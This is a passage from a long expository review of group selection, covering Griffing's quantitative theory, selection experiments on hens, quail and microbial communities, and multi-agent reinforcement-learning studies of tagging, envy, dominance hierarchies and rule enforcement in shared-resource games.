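If C is below −V_D/(n − 1), this sum is negative, and selecting for a trait lowers that trait, which is Griffing's result. The covariance has to be negative enough for the size of the group, though accounts of the result sometimes suggest that any negative covariance is sufficient.

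Choosing whole groups avoids the reversal. The response then depends on the variance of total breeding values,

V_T = V_D + 2(n − 1)C + (n − 1)²V_S,

where V_S is the variance of indirect effects. A variance can't be negative, so the expected response can't be either. This holds only if the animals go on living in groups of the size in which the breeder tested them. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, showed that neither individual nor group selection guarantees an improvement when the group size changes. The company's hens had gone from cages of one to cages of 12.

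### Weighting the individual and the group

A breeder doesn't have to choose between judging animals and judging cages. Griffing (1969), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups*, worked out an index that combines the two so as to give the largest response and never a negative one. A simpler version scores each animal as

I_i = P_i + g Σ P_j,

where the sum covers its group-mates. At g = 0 only the animal's own record counts. At g = 1 everyone in a cage has the same score, so the breeder keeps or rejects whole cages.

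Ellen and colleagues give the response to this index. If r is the relatedness of group-mates, the response is proportional to

[g + r + (n − 2)gr]V_T + (1 − g)(1 − r)[V_D + (n − 1)C],

divided by the standard deviation of the index. Only the second part can be negative. It disappears if g is 1, because nobody is selecting within cages any more, and also if r is 1, because cage-mates are then identical and a harmful animal suffers from its own genes in the others. Weighting the group and housing relatives together also reinforce each other through the product gr. In a cage of 16 half-siblings, for which r is 0.25, with g at 0.23, that product contributes 0.81 to the first bracket, while g and r on their own contribute 0.48.

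### Quail with relatives and with strangers

*MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL*, by Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, reports an experiment on the effect of relatedness among cage-mates. Quail fight and sometimes kill each other, and the researchers left their beaks intact. They bred two lines for weight at 43 days, in cages of 16. In the kin line, each cage held the offspring of one father, while in the random line, no two birds in a cage had the same father. Birds that died before weighing, usually after fighting or pecking, counted as zero grams, so each killing took a whole bird's weight off the cage's total.

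In both lines, the researchers chose breeding birds using best linear unbiased prediction, a standard method that estimates an animal's genetic merit from its own records and those of its relatives. In the kin line the relatives were also cage-mates, so the method implicitly gave weight to the cage's performance. The effect was roughly that of an index with g = 0.23, compared with g = 0 in the random line.

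A new batch hatched every three weeks, and the best birds so far replaced weaker breeders. Over 18 cycles, weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle in the kin line and by 0.13 grams in the random line. The standard errors were 0.31 and 0.40, so the random line may not have improved at all. The theory had predicted gains of 1.8 and 0.1 grams per cycle.

The estimated variances explain why selection did so little among strangers. V_D was 24.6, V_S was 1.04 and C was −1.2, so birds with genes for faster growth tended to hold back their cage-mates slightly. With 15 cage-mates, V_D + 15C is only 24.6 − 18 = 6.6. If C had been below −1.64, selecting heavy birds would have produced lighter ones. These figures are approximate because the researchers corrected them for a bias using an estimate of its size from earlier work.

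V_T, however, is 24.6 − 36 + 234 = 222.6. That is nine times the direct variance, and more than the whole variance in weight among birds in unrelated groups, which is about 165 by the same figures. V_T is so large because each bird's small indirect effect falls on 15 others. When V_T exceeds the variance in weight, a population can improve by more than the selection differential, which is impossible in the usual theory. Muir had seen this in the first generations of his hens, and recalls an audience at a European university telling him that he didn't know what he was talking about.

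In cycles 10 to 18, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 per cent of birds in the kin line and 8.5 per cent in the random line. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but selection may not have caused all of it. Chicks in both lines spent their first two weeks with birds that had the same father. The kin birds then moved to their new cages together, while the random birds moved in with strangers, and birds may fight more with strangers. The difference in weight gain is more reliable evidence of selection's effect, because a constant disadvantage from moving in with strangers wouldn't by itself widen the gap between the lines with each cycle.

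The quail results suggest that relatedness matters a lot, although Wilson dismissed it as an explanation of the hen results because siblings shared cages under both methods. With the variances above and equally intense selection, the formula predicts that choosing single birds in half-sibling cages produces about 1.7 times the response of choosing whole cages of unrelated birds. Muir told Wilson that group selection with randomly formed groups "does not work very well". Housing relatives together helps partly because it makes cages differ more from one another. It also makes a bird's own record more informative, because a bird that carries genes for pecking is likely to have been pecked by siblings that carry them too.

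In principle, a breeder could avoid family cages by estimating each bird's direct and indirect effects separately and selecting on the total. A companion experiment did this with randomly caged quail and achieved a gain of 0.52 grams per cycle, more than the random line but less than half as much as the kin line. Muir and colleagues blame errors in the estimated variances, which also change as selection proceeds. The kin line didn't need these estimates because its birds were housed with their siblings.

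### What whole families cost in inbreeding

Keeping or rejecting whole families leaves few families to breed from. Suppose a breeder has 24 cages, each with the offspring of a different father, and keeps every bird in the best four. If the birds mate at random, a quarter of matings will be between birds with the same father. Offspring of half-siblings have an inbreeding coefficient of 12.5 per cent, so the average for the new generation will be about 3 per cent. If the breeder instead chose the same number of birds evenly from 12 of the cages, the average would be about 1 per cent. Both figures assume that the birds have different mothers. Inbreeding also accumulates over the generations.

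Inbreeding makes animals less healthy and less fertile, and useful gene variants disappear by chance along with the rejected families. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel therefore consider selecting whole families good for quick results but unsustainable in commercial poultry, which has already lost much of its genetic diversity. They prefer family cages with a modest weight, g, on the group. For half-siblings, a g of 0.2 achieves nearly all the response of whole-cage selection. For unrelated birds, the same weight achieves most of that response, and a g of about 0.8 is needed to achieve nearly all of it. Ellen and colleagues recommend that breeders who select between families limit how much each family contributes.

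### Why killing paid in the beetles and not in the hens

Cannibalism occurred in both these hens and Wade's beetles. Eating the young improved the group score in the beetle lines selected for small populations, but a death among the hens lowered it, because the cage lost all the eggs the victim would have laid. The cages became more peaceful because injuries reduced the score, and group selection with a different score could have made them more violent.

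Counting eggs per surviving hen instead of per hen housed could have changed the result. Suppose nine of the 12 hens in one cage die early and the three survivors each lay 0.9 eggs a day, while in another cage all 12 live and each lay 0.68. The first cage scores higher per surviving hen, but only about a third as high per hen housed. A breeder who used eggs per surviving hen might have selected for hens that kill their cagemates.

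Fewer deaths don't necessarily mean gentler hens. Ellen and colleagues point out that cannibalism depends on the victim's genes as well as the pecker's, so a cage can improve because its hens are harder to injure. Muir's hens do seem to have become hardier, since they also survived heat better than the control and commercial lines, but they fought less too. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a behavioural study with the same main title as Muir's paper, observed the three stocks in 48 cages of 12 hens each. The group-selected hens had the fewest aggressive encounters and the commercial hens had the most.

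The change did not extend to every setting. When Craig and Muir staged contests between pairs of birds, group-selected and control hens did not differ, but group-selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. Selection had been based on hens in their home cages, so fighting between males did not reduce the egg output being measured.

The benefits of group selection may not last when the animals are bred or housed with more aggressive lines. Crossing the group-selected hens with a commercial line produced offspring whose aggression and death rate were closer to the commercial line's. Muir says a pig-breeding company had good results with group selection until new owners dropped the lines because the pigs "got the crap beat out of them" when mixed with others. The hens and pigs had met only their own lines during selection, so nothing had favoured the ability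 to withstand more aggressive animals from other lines. Still, *The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare* reports that selecting pigs for their indirect effects on growth reduced biting and tail damage.

### Suppression that costs the cage nothing

If the pecking gene instead gave a carrier 11 more eggs, while each of her 11 cage-mates still lost one, the cage's total would stay the same. Selection of whole cages would then neither favour nor oppose the gene. But if the breeder gave any extra weight to individual records, a carrier would score 12(1 − g) more than a cage-mate without the gene, or about nine eggs at the quail line's g of 0.23. The compromise of giving individual records some weight to limit inbreeding would therefore let this kind of suppression spread, unless cage-mates were so alike that they all had the gene or all lacked it.

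The hen experiments recorded eggs by the cage, so they could not have directly detected hens that laid none. At 0.68 eggs per hen per day, a cage of 12 produces about eight eggs. Since a hen lays at most about one egg a day, nine hens could lay all of them while three laid none. The lower level of fighting makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

That daily limit also protects hens from being shut out altogether. Once the others are laying close to an egg a day, they can't make up for a hen that has stopped, so the cage's score falls. The quail had less protection, because a bird that took a cage-mate's food could gain weight from it. AI agents that can take over one another's work would have even less. In the harvest model, for example, a team could shut out two of its five agents and still reach the highest total.

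## Microbial communities selected for what they do together

Unlike Muir's hens, which did not breed while he was counting a cage's eggs, bacteria in a test tube can fill it with their own descendants before the group is measured. A biologist who wants a mixture of species to break down a pollutant or help a plant grow can set up many small mixtures, called communities, let them grow for a few days, measure how well each does the job, and start the next set from samples of the best. Each pass through this cycle is a round. During a round, the cells divide several times, mutate and crowd one another out, but the measurement at the end does not show any of this.

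The same problem arises when AI agents can copy or retrain themselves during the week, because a new team descends from the agents in the old team on Friday.

### Soil chosen by the plants that grew in it

In 2000, William Swenson, Roberta Elias and David Sloan Wilson selected soil communities, each containing thousands of species, by the size of the plants grown in them. Susan Milius described the design in the Science News article *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving*. The researchers added forest soil to pots of sterilised soil and planted a laboratory strain of mustard. They then used soil from the pots with the biggest plants to start a new set of sterilised pots. In a second line, they did the same with soil from the pots with the smallest plants.

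The two lines diverged, but not steadily. In one round the mass of plants in the high line roughly tripled. The advantage disappeared a round later, then returned. Wilson thought complex systems should behave this way as they evolve apart. Douglas Stoner, a biologist at the University of South Carolina, wondered how long such differences would last. Mueller, Juenger and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Selection on Microbiomes To Breed Microbiomes That Confer Salt Tolerance*, put the gain in above-ground plant mass at about 10 per cent after more than ten rounds, and call the response modest and highly variable. Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* that some control lines improved as well.

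Mueller and colleagues got a much larger effect. They passed root bacteria between plants of a small grass under salt stress, using new seed from the same stock each time so that only the bacteria could change. After nine rounds, plants with the selected bacteria produced 55 to 205 per cent more seed than control plants. Filtering out the bacteria removed the benefit, so viruses and plant chemicals carried over in the liquid could not explain it.

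It is less clear how much of this came from choosing the best plants. The benefit appeared within one to three rounds, and there was no statistically significant further gain in plant mass after that, although the salt was getting harsher. Some control plants received microbes from pots of bare soil and others received no added microbes, but none received bacteria from plants picked at random. So repeatedly growing the bacteria on roots may have helped, whichever plants the researchers chose.

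### What goes wrong between measurements

In *Artificially selecting microbial communities*, Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and Mitri (2019) describe several ways such an experiment can fail. The most familiar is free-riding. Suppose a useful cell diverts 10 per cent of its growth into the task, so it doubles 5.4 times each round while a free-rider doubles six. If free-riders start as one cell in a hundred and nobody selects against them, they will be the majority after 12 rounds. If the task uses 40 per cent of a cell's growth, they will be the majority after three.

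Species can displace one another in the same way without any mutation. If one species doubles six times a round and another five, a mix that starts out even will favour the faster species by about a thousand to one after ten rounds. A sample of a hundred cells will then usually contain none of the slower species, and whatever it contributed is lost.

Differences in the total amount of living matter, or biomass, also affect which tubes are selected. A tube that happens to start with 130 cells instead of 100 will make about 30 per cent more of a product in a short round, even if its cells are no better at making it, so selecting that tube rewards a lucky start. Where the differences in biomass are inherited, selection rewards fast growth, which may be the opposite of what the experimenter wants.

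Any of these can leave an offspring community unlike its parent, so group heritability is low. Mixing the winning communities before founding new ones may also put two species that do well only together into different tubes.

### Contributors and free-riders in a simulated community

Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019), in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, modelled a community of two species. Helper cells digest farm waste and release a by-product without reducing their own growth. Manufacturer cells need the by-product to grow, and they put a fraction f of their potential growth into making a product the experimenter wants, such as a drug. Both species consume the same nutrient. The group criterion is the total product at the end of the round. At f = 0 the Manufacturers make no product, and if f is too high they grow too slowly to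 survive alongside the Helpers. Output is highest at f = 0.41.

Each round had 100 communities, which started with about 100 units of biomass each and grew through roughly six doublings. Half of all mutations to f set it to zero, which created free-riders, and the rest raised or lowered it by a few per cent. The best community founded 60 to 70 of the next 100, and the runner-up founded the rest.

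When Xie and colleagues chose communities at random, free-riders took over and output fell to zero. Choosing the best ones prevented the collapse but hardly raised output. Sampling error limited the gains, since someone who tries to pipette 100 cells may get anything from 70 to 130. In one round they examined closely, the community with the highest output had a below-median f. It won because it started with more cells and a larger share of Helpers, whose by-product got the Manufacturers growing sooner, but its offspring inherited neither advantage.

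Two changes in procedure made selection effective again. When a cell sorter gave each new community the same biomass and the same ratio of species as its siblings, f and output rose nearly to their best values. Fixing only the biomass or only the ratio did not help. Longer rounds also worked, because communities with a poor start could catch up after the others had used up their nutrient and stopped growing.

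Output also improved somewhat when the top ten communities each founded ten new ones, but not when the top two each founded fifty. Choosing more communities gives good ones that had bad luck another chance. When sorting had already removed most of the luck, breeding mainly from the single best community worked better. But if the measurement of output was off by around 10 per cent, selection needed both sorting and the wider choice of communities.

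The successful runs required cells to give up growth. At f = 0.41, a Manufacturer helps by forgoing about two-fifths of its potential growth to make the product. In one set of runs, Xie and colleagues let the Helpers evolve a maximum growth rate of up to 0.8, while the Manufacturers could reach only 0.7. Under the ineffective procedure, the Helpers evolved to their limit and drove the Manufacturers almost extinct. Under the effective ones, the Helpers' growth rate stayed far below its limit and below the Manufacturers' rate, because communities with fast Helpers made little product and left no offspring. This restraint is closer to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind than the Manufacturers' help, and it evolved even though a faster Helper would have outgrown the others in its own tube.

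However, only f and the cells' growth traits could mutate in the model, so a Manufacturer could not evolve a toxin that held the Helpers back. The simulation therefore can't show whether selection would have favoured Helpers that restrained themselves over Manufacturers that suppressed them.

Xie and Shou (2021), in *Steering ecological-evolutionary dynamics to improve artificial selection of microbial communities*, used the same two species to find out why progress is often slow. They mapped how output depends on f and on the ratio of species at the start of a round. Offspring communities inherit f but not the ratio, because the Manufacturers' dependence on the by-product pulls each community towards the same steady ratio by the end of the round, whatever its starting ratio.

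That steady ratio need not be the best one, and even with cell sorting, output never reached its theoretical maximum. The steady ratio can also lie where output depends heavily on small chance differences in how a community is founded and only weakly on f, which leaves selection little heritable variation to act on. To counter this, Xie and Shou added extra Helpers to every new community, making up 30 per cent of its biomass in one version. The extra Helpers no longer affected the ratio by the end of the round, but they moved the starting ratio to a region where differences in f affected output more, and output improved faster.

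### Communities that came to resemble their parents

When the experimenter adds cells in every round, inheritance depends on the experimenter. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) simulated communities that evolved their own reliable form of inheritance.

The simulated communities contained red and blue cells and were selected for how close they came to an even mix, called purple. The simulation ran for 10,000 rounds with 1,000 communities, each of which began with 15 cells. At the end of each round, offspring of the surviving communities replaced the 200 furthest from purple. Mutations could change how fast a cell grew and how strongly it held back cells of the other colour. Communities never exchanged cells.

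Red cells grew faster at first. When communities were removed at random, the purple ones were gone in fewer than ten rounds. With selection, most communities still came out too red for a few tens of rounds, and purple ones survived only because the worst communities kept being removed. Over thousands of rounds, the cells evolved until almost any starting mix grew into an even one. After Doulcier and colleagues stopped selecting, communities of evolved cells kept producing purple offspring for more than 200 rounds, even with mutation switched on, whereas communities of ancestral cells turned a single colour in fewer than ten.

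This happened without any lineage giving up growth. Growth rates rose, so the cells became crowded before the round ended and began to limit one another. Red cells then came to hold back blue ones, while blue cells stopped affecting red ones. In the simulation, red cells alone level off at 1,875 and blue cells alone at 5,000. The mix comes out even because red cells keep the blue ones down to 1,875 too.

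That is suppression, which is exactly what the criterion selected for. A red cell that suppresses blue cells more strongly does no worse than other red cells, so selection within the community doesn't oppose it. If the criterion had been the total number of cells, suppression would have lowered a community's score, because a community whose two colours didn't interact would reach 6,875 cells instead of 3,750.

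The result depends partly on how the cells could interact. The main model allowed only competition between colours. When Doulcier and colleagues also allowed exploitation and mutual benefit, selection tended to make the two colours less harmful to each other. When the cells could not interact, their growth rates became equal. Communities then kept their colour on average, but nothing inside them corrected chance deviations, so keeping them purple again depended on removing the communities that failed. Very short rounds or very few founders can also prevent correction from evolving, because the cells never become crowded enough to affect one another.

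### How often selection beat random choice

Selecting microbial communities has worked less well in experiments than simulations suggest is possible. Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, combined 13 experiments from seven publications, all of which had control lines with randomly chosen communities. The selected lines beat the controls by 28 per cent on average, but this was not significantly different from zero, as the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7 per cent worse to 76 per cent better.

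Yu and colleagues write that eight of the 13 experiments moved in the intended direction, although their own table shows nine. Both counts overstate the method's success. Four of the nine differed from their controls by less than 5 per cent, including a pollutant experiment that Swenson also published in 2000, which finished 0.2 per cent ahead. By contrast, communities selected to break down an antifungal drug did about nine times as well as the controls. Without that experiment, the average advantage falls to 9 per cent, which just misses statistical significance. The two largest effects also came from experiments with only one selected line each, so chance events in a single line could account for much of them.

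Experiments that mixed the winning communities did worse than those that kept them apart, and experiments with more communities per line did better. Both patterns remained when Yu and colleagues left out the antifungal experiment. Thirteen experiments were too few to test much else or to make the exact figures very reliable.

In one study in the collection, experimenters selected some lines of microbial communities for more biomass and others for less. The lines selected for more ended slightly below their controls, whether or not the experimenters mixed the winning communities. The lines selected for less ended 8 per cent below their controls with mixing and 13 per cent below without it. Wade and McCauley's beetles had shown a similar asymmetry between selection for more and selection for less.

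### A better mix of species or better behaviour

A community can improve because its members change or because it has different members. In a 2024 experiment, Arias-Sánchez and colleagues could check which had happened. They tried to clean up metalworking fluid, an industrial pollutant, using communities drawn from 11 bacterial species. Each of the 29 communities started with four species in about equal numbers. After four days the researchers measured how much of the pollution each community had removed, with a penalty if any species had died out. They then separated the species in the ten best communities and built 29 new communities resembling those ten, with one species exchanged in 21 of them.

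Selection beat random choice by a modest margin in this experiment. After 18 rounds, the five best selected communities removed 73.4 per cent of the pollution on average, compared with 63.5 per cent for the five best in a parallel line where communities were chosen at random. The five best at the start had removed 62.3 per cent.

The improvement came from finding a better set of species, and evolution contributed little. Ten of the 11 species showed no significant difference from their ancestors in growth or clean-up. The exception, *Comamonas testosteroni*, reached about 11 times its ancestor's numbers but became slightly worse at the collective task, removing 51.7 per cent of the pollution instead of 56.4.

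Cooperation was imperfect in the best community too. It included *Aeromonas caviae*, which removed only 11 per cent of the pollution by itself. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues call it a free-rider, but it seems to have hindered other species as well. When they paired it with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a good degrader, removal was 13 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for *Agrobacterium* alone. Taking *Aeromonas* out of the fourth-best community raised removal from 30 to 47 per cent. *Aeromonas* probably stayed partly because every community had to have four species. *Agrobacterium* did at least as well as the best community when its only partner was *Alcaligenes faecalis*, which removed just 2 per cent on its own.

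The penalty for extinctions seems to have had some effect, since fewer species died out in the selected line than in the random one. It may also have kept out *Pseudomonas fulva*, the species that removed the most pollution on its own (66 per cent). *P. fulva* appeared in only two of the ten best communities, and in 12 of the 20 selected communities that lost a species. An operator who penalises takeovers by one type of agent might likewise lose some very capable agents.

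The experiment was an inefficient search. The rules allowed only 174 combinations of four species, and the researchers tested 167 of them. They calculated that the 1,044 cultures they measured would have been enough to test every combination six times. A method like this makes more sense when there are too many combinations to test them all.

Vessman and colleagues simulated that situation with 15 species, which can form 32,767 different communities. The new method of taking the winners apart and exchanging species raised the best community's score by 0.22 over 50 rounds, and it found the best of all 32,767 communities in 17 of 50 runs. The standard propagule-pool and migrant-pool methods left the best score slightly lower than at the start.

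Cells in these simulations had to divide their food between growth and breaking down toxins. Average investment in toxin removal rose across communities but tended to fall within each species. Selection between communities favoured species that invested heavily, while selection inside the tubes made those species invest less. This lower investment did little harm because the faster-growing cells became more numerous. When Vessman and colleagues rebuilt the final communities from ancestral cells, the scores were only 0.006 lower. Switching off mutation made no detectable difference to the method's performance.

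An operator could run the same check on AI agents by rebuilding a winning team from its members' original versions. If the rebuilt team scores as well, selection has found a good combination of agents, but may not have improved how they behave towards one another.

The simulated gains also depended on the experimenter restoring equal numbers of each species in every round. When Vessman and colleagues grew and diluted the best communities for another 25 rounds without doing this, the score fell by 0.21, nearly the whole improvement. Communities from the standard methods lost only 0.02 or 0.03, but they had gained little.

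In at least one experiment with living bacteria, described by Arias-Sánchez and colleagues in their 2019 article, members gave up growth for the group. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues ran the experiment in 2014, selecting groups of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to study how multicellular life might begin. Group-level selection limited cheats and came to favour lineages that sacrificed some of their own fitness for the group's. All the bacteria belonged to one species, so a better mix of species can't explain the result.

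## What individually trained agents learn to do to one another in shared-resource games

A reinforcement-learning agent can change its behaviour completely through learning, so a team may come to act quite differently even if no member is copied or deleted. In most of the studies below, each agent earned its own reward, and the researchers did not keep or discard groups according to a collective result. The studies therefore show which strategies learning can find, rather than the effects of group selection. An operator who later culled whole groups would be choosing among those strategies.

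### Harvest, Cleanup and tagging

Much of this research uses two games played on a grid of squares. In Harvest, an agent earns one point for each apple it picks. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and if agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there again until the game resets. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which a bare spot has a 10 per cent chance per step of producing an apple if more than four apples are within two squares of it, a 1 per cent chance if only one or two are, and no chance if none are. Whoever takes the last apple in a patch gets a point, but all the agents lose the patch. Agents can avoid this by restraint, which here means leaving some apples unpicked.

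Cleanup, a game from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), requires agents to help the group instead. Apples grow in a field only while a separate river is reasonably clean. Waste keeps building up in the river, and cleaning it earns no points. An agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if every agent does that, no apples grow. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same conflict of interest among human players.

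Most versions also let agents fire a beam at one another, which researchers call tagging. The shooter usually gets no direct reward for it. In some versions tagging removes the target from the game for a while, and in others it takes points from the target. Tagging is a form of suppression, and it counts as policing only if the agents it hits are the ones gaining at the group's expense.

### Tagging when apples are scarce

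Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on Gathering, a simpler game in which each apple reappears a fixed time after someone takes it. An agent that hits the other twice with the beam removes it from the game for a set period. They varied how quickly apples came back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more where apples were scarce and removed agents stayed out for long periods. If apples came back faster than one agent could collect them, removing the other agent brought no benefit, and the agents did not learn to do it.

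Tagging hurt the tagged agent without benefiting the pair. Removing a picker doesn't help the supply in Gathering, because leaving apples unpicked does not make more of them grow. In the settings that qualified as social dilemmas, two peaceful agents earned more than two aggressive ones. Aggression persisted because two agents that both fire take turns having the apples to themselves, while an agent that never fires never has them to itself. An operator who copied the pairs with the most apples would therefore select against tagging, just as keeping the most productive pools would have selected against aggressive water striders.

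Agents that gave more weight to future rewards tagged more, probably because tagging brings a reward only later, when the shooter can pick apples without interference. Agents with larger neural networks also tagged more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents get a larger reward for catching prey together, which takes more coordination than hunting alone. Larger networks made agents more cooperative in this game. More capable agents may therefore become either more or less aggressive, depending on which behaviour is harder to learn. These networks were tiny by current standards, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the results don't show whether the pattern holds for much larger ones.

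### A commons that recovered through exclusion

In Harvest, unlike Gathering, removing an agent can raise the total yield. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents on an open map, where a tagged agent sat out 25 of the game's 1,000 steps. They tracked the total yield and three other measures. Equality was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Sustainability was the average time at which agents collected their apples, and peace was the time agents spent untagged.

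For about the first 900 games, the yield was close to its highest level. Agents wandered and picked whatever apples they came upon. They found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped, so peace rose. Sustainability was already falling because the agents were getting better at finding apples. It then collapsed, with agents picking so fast that they emptied the map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

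After about 1,500 games, yield and sustainability began to recover and eventually rose slightly above their starting levels, while peace declined steadily. Agents had learned that tagging a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for the shooter, and they went on to tag even when apples were more plentiful. Each time-out removed a picker and gave the apples time to regrow. If every agent spent half its time tagged, only six of the twelve would be picking at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the game ended. The recovery therefore seems to have come mainly from exclusion, as in the five-agent harvest model, where shutting out two agents raised the total.

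Some agents did learn restraint, but mostly once they had excluded the others. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to keep the rest out of one part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while the others stripped most of the remaining area. An agent alone on a small map also learned to harvest sustainably. An agent with sole access gets the full benefit of any apple it leaves unpicked, which would explain both results. An operator who saw well-stocked territories might conclude that the agents holding them were restrained, but those agents could behave very differently if others were able to get in.

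Equality among agents depended on how easily they could guard an area. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions and let all agents tag one another. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out collected far more than the rest. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but if one region was richer, the others never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

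The agents also learned to tag more than was good for the group. When Perolat and colleagues mixed taggers and non-taggers from late in training, taggers did better than non-taggers in every mix, so if each agent could choose, all of them would end up tagging. Yet total yield was highest when seven of the agents did not tag. Selection between groups on total yield would therefore favour less tagging than individual learning produces, but it would still favour groups in which some agents suppress others by tagging them.

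### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues took a different approach and changed what agents find rewarding. They started from a formula that economists use for people who dislike inequality. If r_i is what agent i earns in a group of N, its adjusted reward is

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where the sums cover its group-mates. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead of it, which works like envy. The β term lowers its reward when it is ahead of others, which works like guilt. Because agents rarely earn points at the same moment, the researchers compared running averages of recent rewards. Their best results came from an α of 5 and a β of 0.05.

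In Cleanup, guilt raised the group's total but envy did not. The total was low when agents had neither, but in groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned and the total was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since that grows apples for the others. The two cleaners gave up time in the field to do this. Guilt helped only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Guilt would probably have a positive between-group term and a negative within-group term in the Price equation, as help usually does.

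Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing. In this version, the beam fined its target 50 points and took one from the shooter. With an α of 5 and four group-mates, an envious agent loses 1.25 points of adjusted reward for each point that a group-mate is ahead of it. Fining a group-mate who is 50 points ahead can therefore reduce the agent's envy penalty by more than 50 points, in exchange for losing one. The agents who get ahead in Harvest tend to be those who overpick, so envious agents ended up policing overpicking.

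The policing was very wasteful because each fine destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples. The fined agents lost most of those points. The group therefore picked many more apples than it had points at the end. An operator who scored groups by apples picked would rate the envious group much higher than one who scored them by points.

Envy also led to suppression that helped nobody. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer one's uncollected apples. Ordinary agents never pressed it, but envious agents did, even though it gained them no apples. The same preference can therefore produce policing in one game and spite in another. Hughes and colleagues set the strengths of envy and guilt by hand, but other researchers have since used selection on group return to shape what agents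 find rewarding.

### Dominance hierarchies

When two agents want the same thing, they can avoid a damaging fight if one of them always gives way. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using populations of six agents that met in random pairs. Each agent saw only which opponent it faced, then played either hawk or dove. A hawk facing a dove earned 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each.

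The agents learned to be hawks towards some opponents and doves towards others, and each pair settled into a fixed relationship. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Which agent ended up on top was arbitrary, but nearly all the hierarchies were strict rankings. Only 17 contained a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

A pair with one hawk and one dove earns 3 points in total, more than any other combination. In a strict ranking of six, the agents therefore average 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2 points per meeting from top to bottom, or 1.5 overall. If the agents could not recognise one another, then in the equilibrium where all of them play hawk with the same probability, 5/13, each would lose about 0.77 points per meeting. Every agent except the lowest-ranked does better under the hierarchy.

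An operator who scored groups by total points would favour hierarchies over groups that kept fighting. If the agents in each pair took turns at being the hawk, the total would be the same as in a hierarchy, and everyone would average 1.5. The agents in this experiment had no obvious way to take turns, since they saw only who their opponent was.

Hierarchies also passed to new groups. Rachum and colleagues mixed a few experienced agents with untrained ones. When a subordinate played hawk, a dominant agent usually did the same, and both lost 10, which worked as a punishment. With two experienced agents and four new ones, the relationships among the new agents matched those in the old hierarchy with a median fidelity of 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. A hierarchy could therefore contribute to group heritability even if an operator copied only part of a winning team, because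 the new agents would learn their ranks from the copied ones.

### Enforcing useful and useless rules

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents can learn to enforce a rule whose purpose they don't know. Eight agents at a time picked berries of 24 kinds, worth four points each. One kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only one point per berry. The delay made it very hard to learn which kind of berry was responsible.

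In one condition, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a colour that only the others could see. A tagged agent lost 35 points whether or not it was marked. The tagger gained a net 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it wasn't. Agents first learned to stop tagging unmarked agents, then to tag marked ones reliably, and only after that to avoid the poisonous berry. Without the rule against eating it, they never learned to avoid it.

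Adding a pointless rule against eating a harmless berry gave agents more chances to practise punishing, and they became better at avoiding the poisonous berries. They were also less prone to relapse into tagging agents that had broken no rule. The group's total reward was higher than with the useful rule alone, but only in the middle of training.

The losses fell first on the punished agents, including those that had eaten something harmless. Each correct punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points, and each mistaken one reduced it by 55. The punishers gained points overall, whereas individuals in Frank's models lose by policing. The punishment also fits the definition of policing poorly, because an agent that eats the poisonous berry mainly harms itself. The environment supplied the rules, the marks and the reward for punishing, so the experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce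 rules but not that they would invent them.

Agents can also follow shared rules without punishing anyone. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents and maintained them as the population changed. This avoids the losses from fines and time-outs, but the researchers built in the agents' willingness to comply and studied only how agents learn what the rules are.

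### When every agent receives the team's total

A shared team reward looks like a simple way to stop agents from suppressing one another. If every agent receives the team's total, no agent gains by taking an apple that a team-mate would have picked just as quickly.

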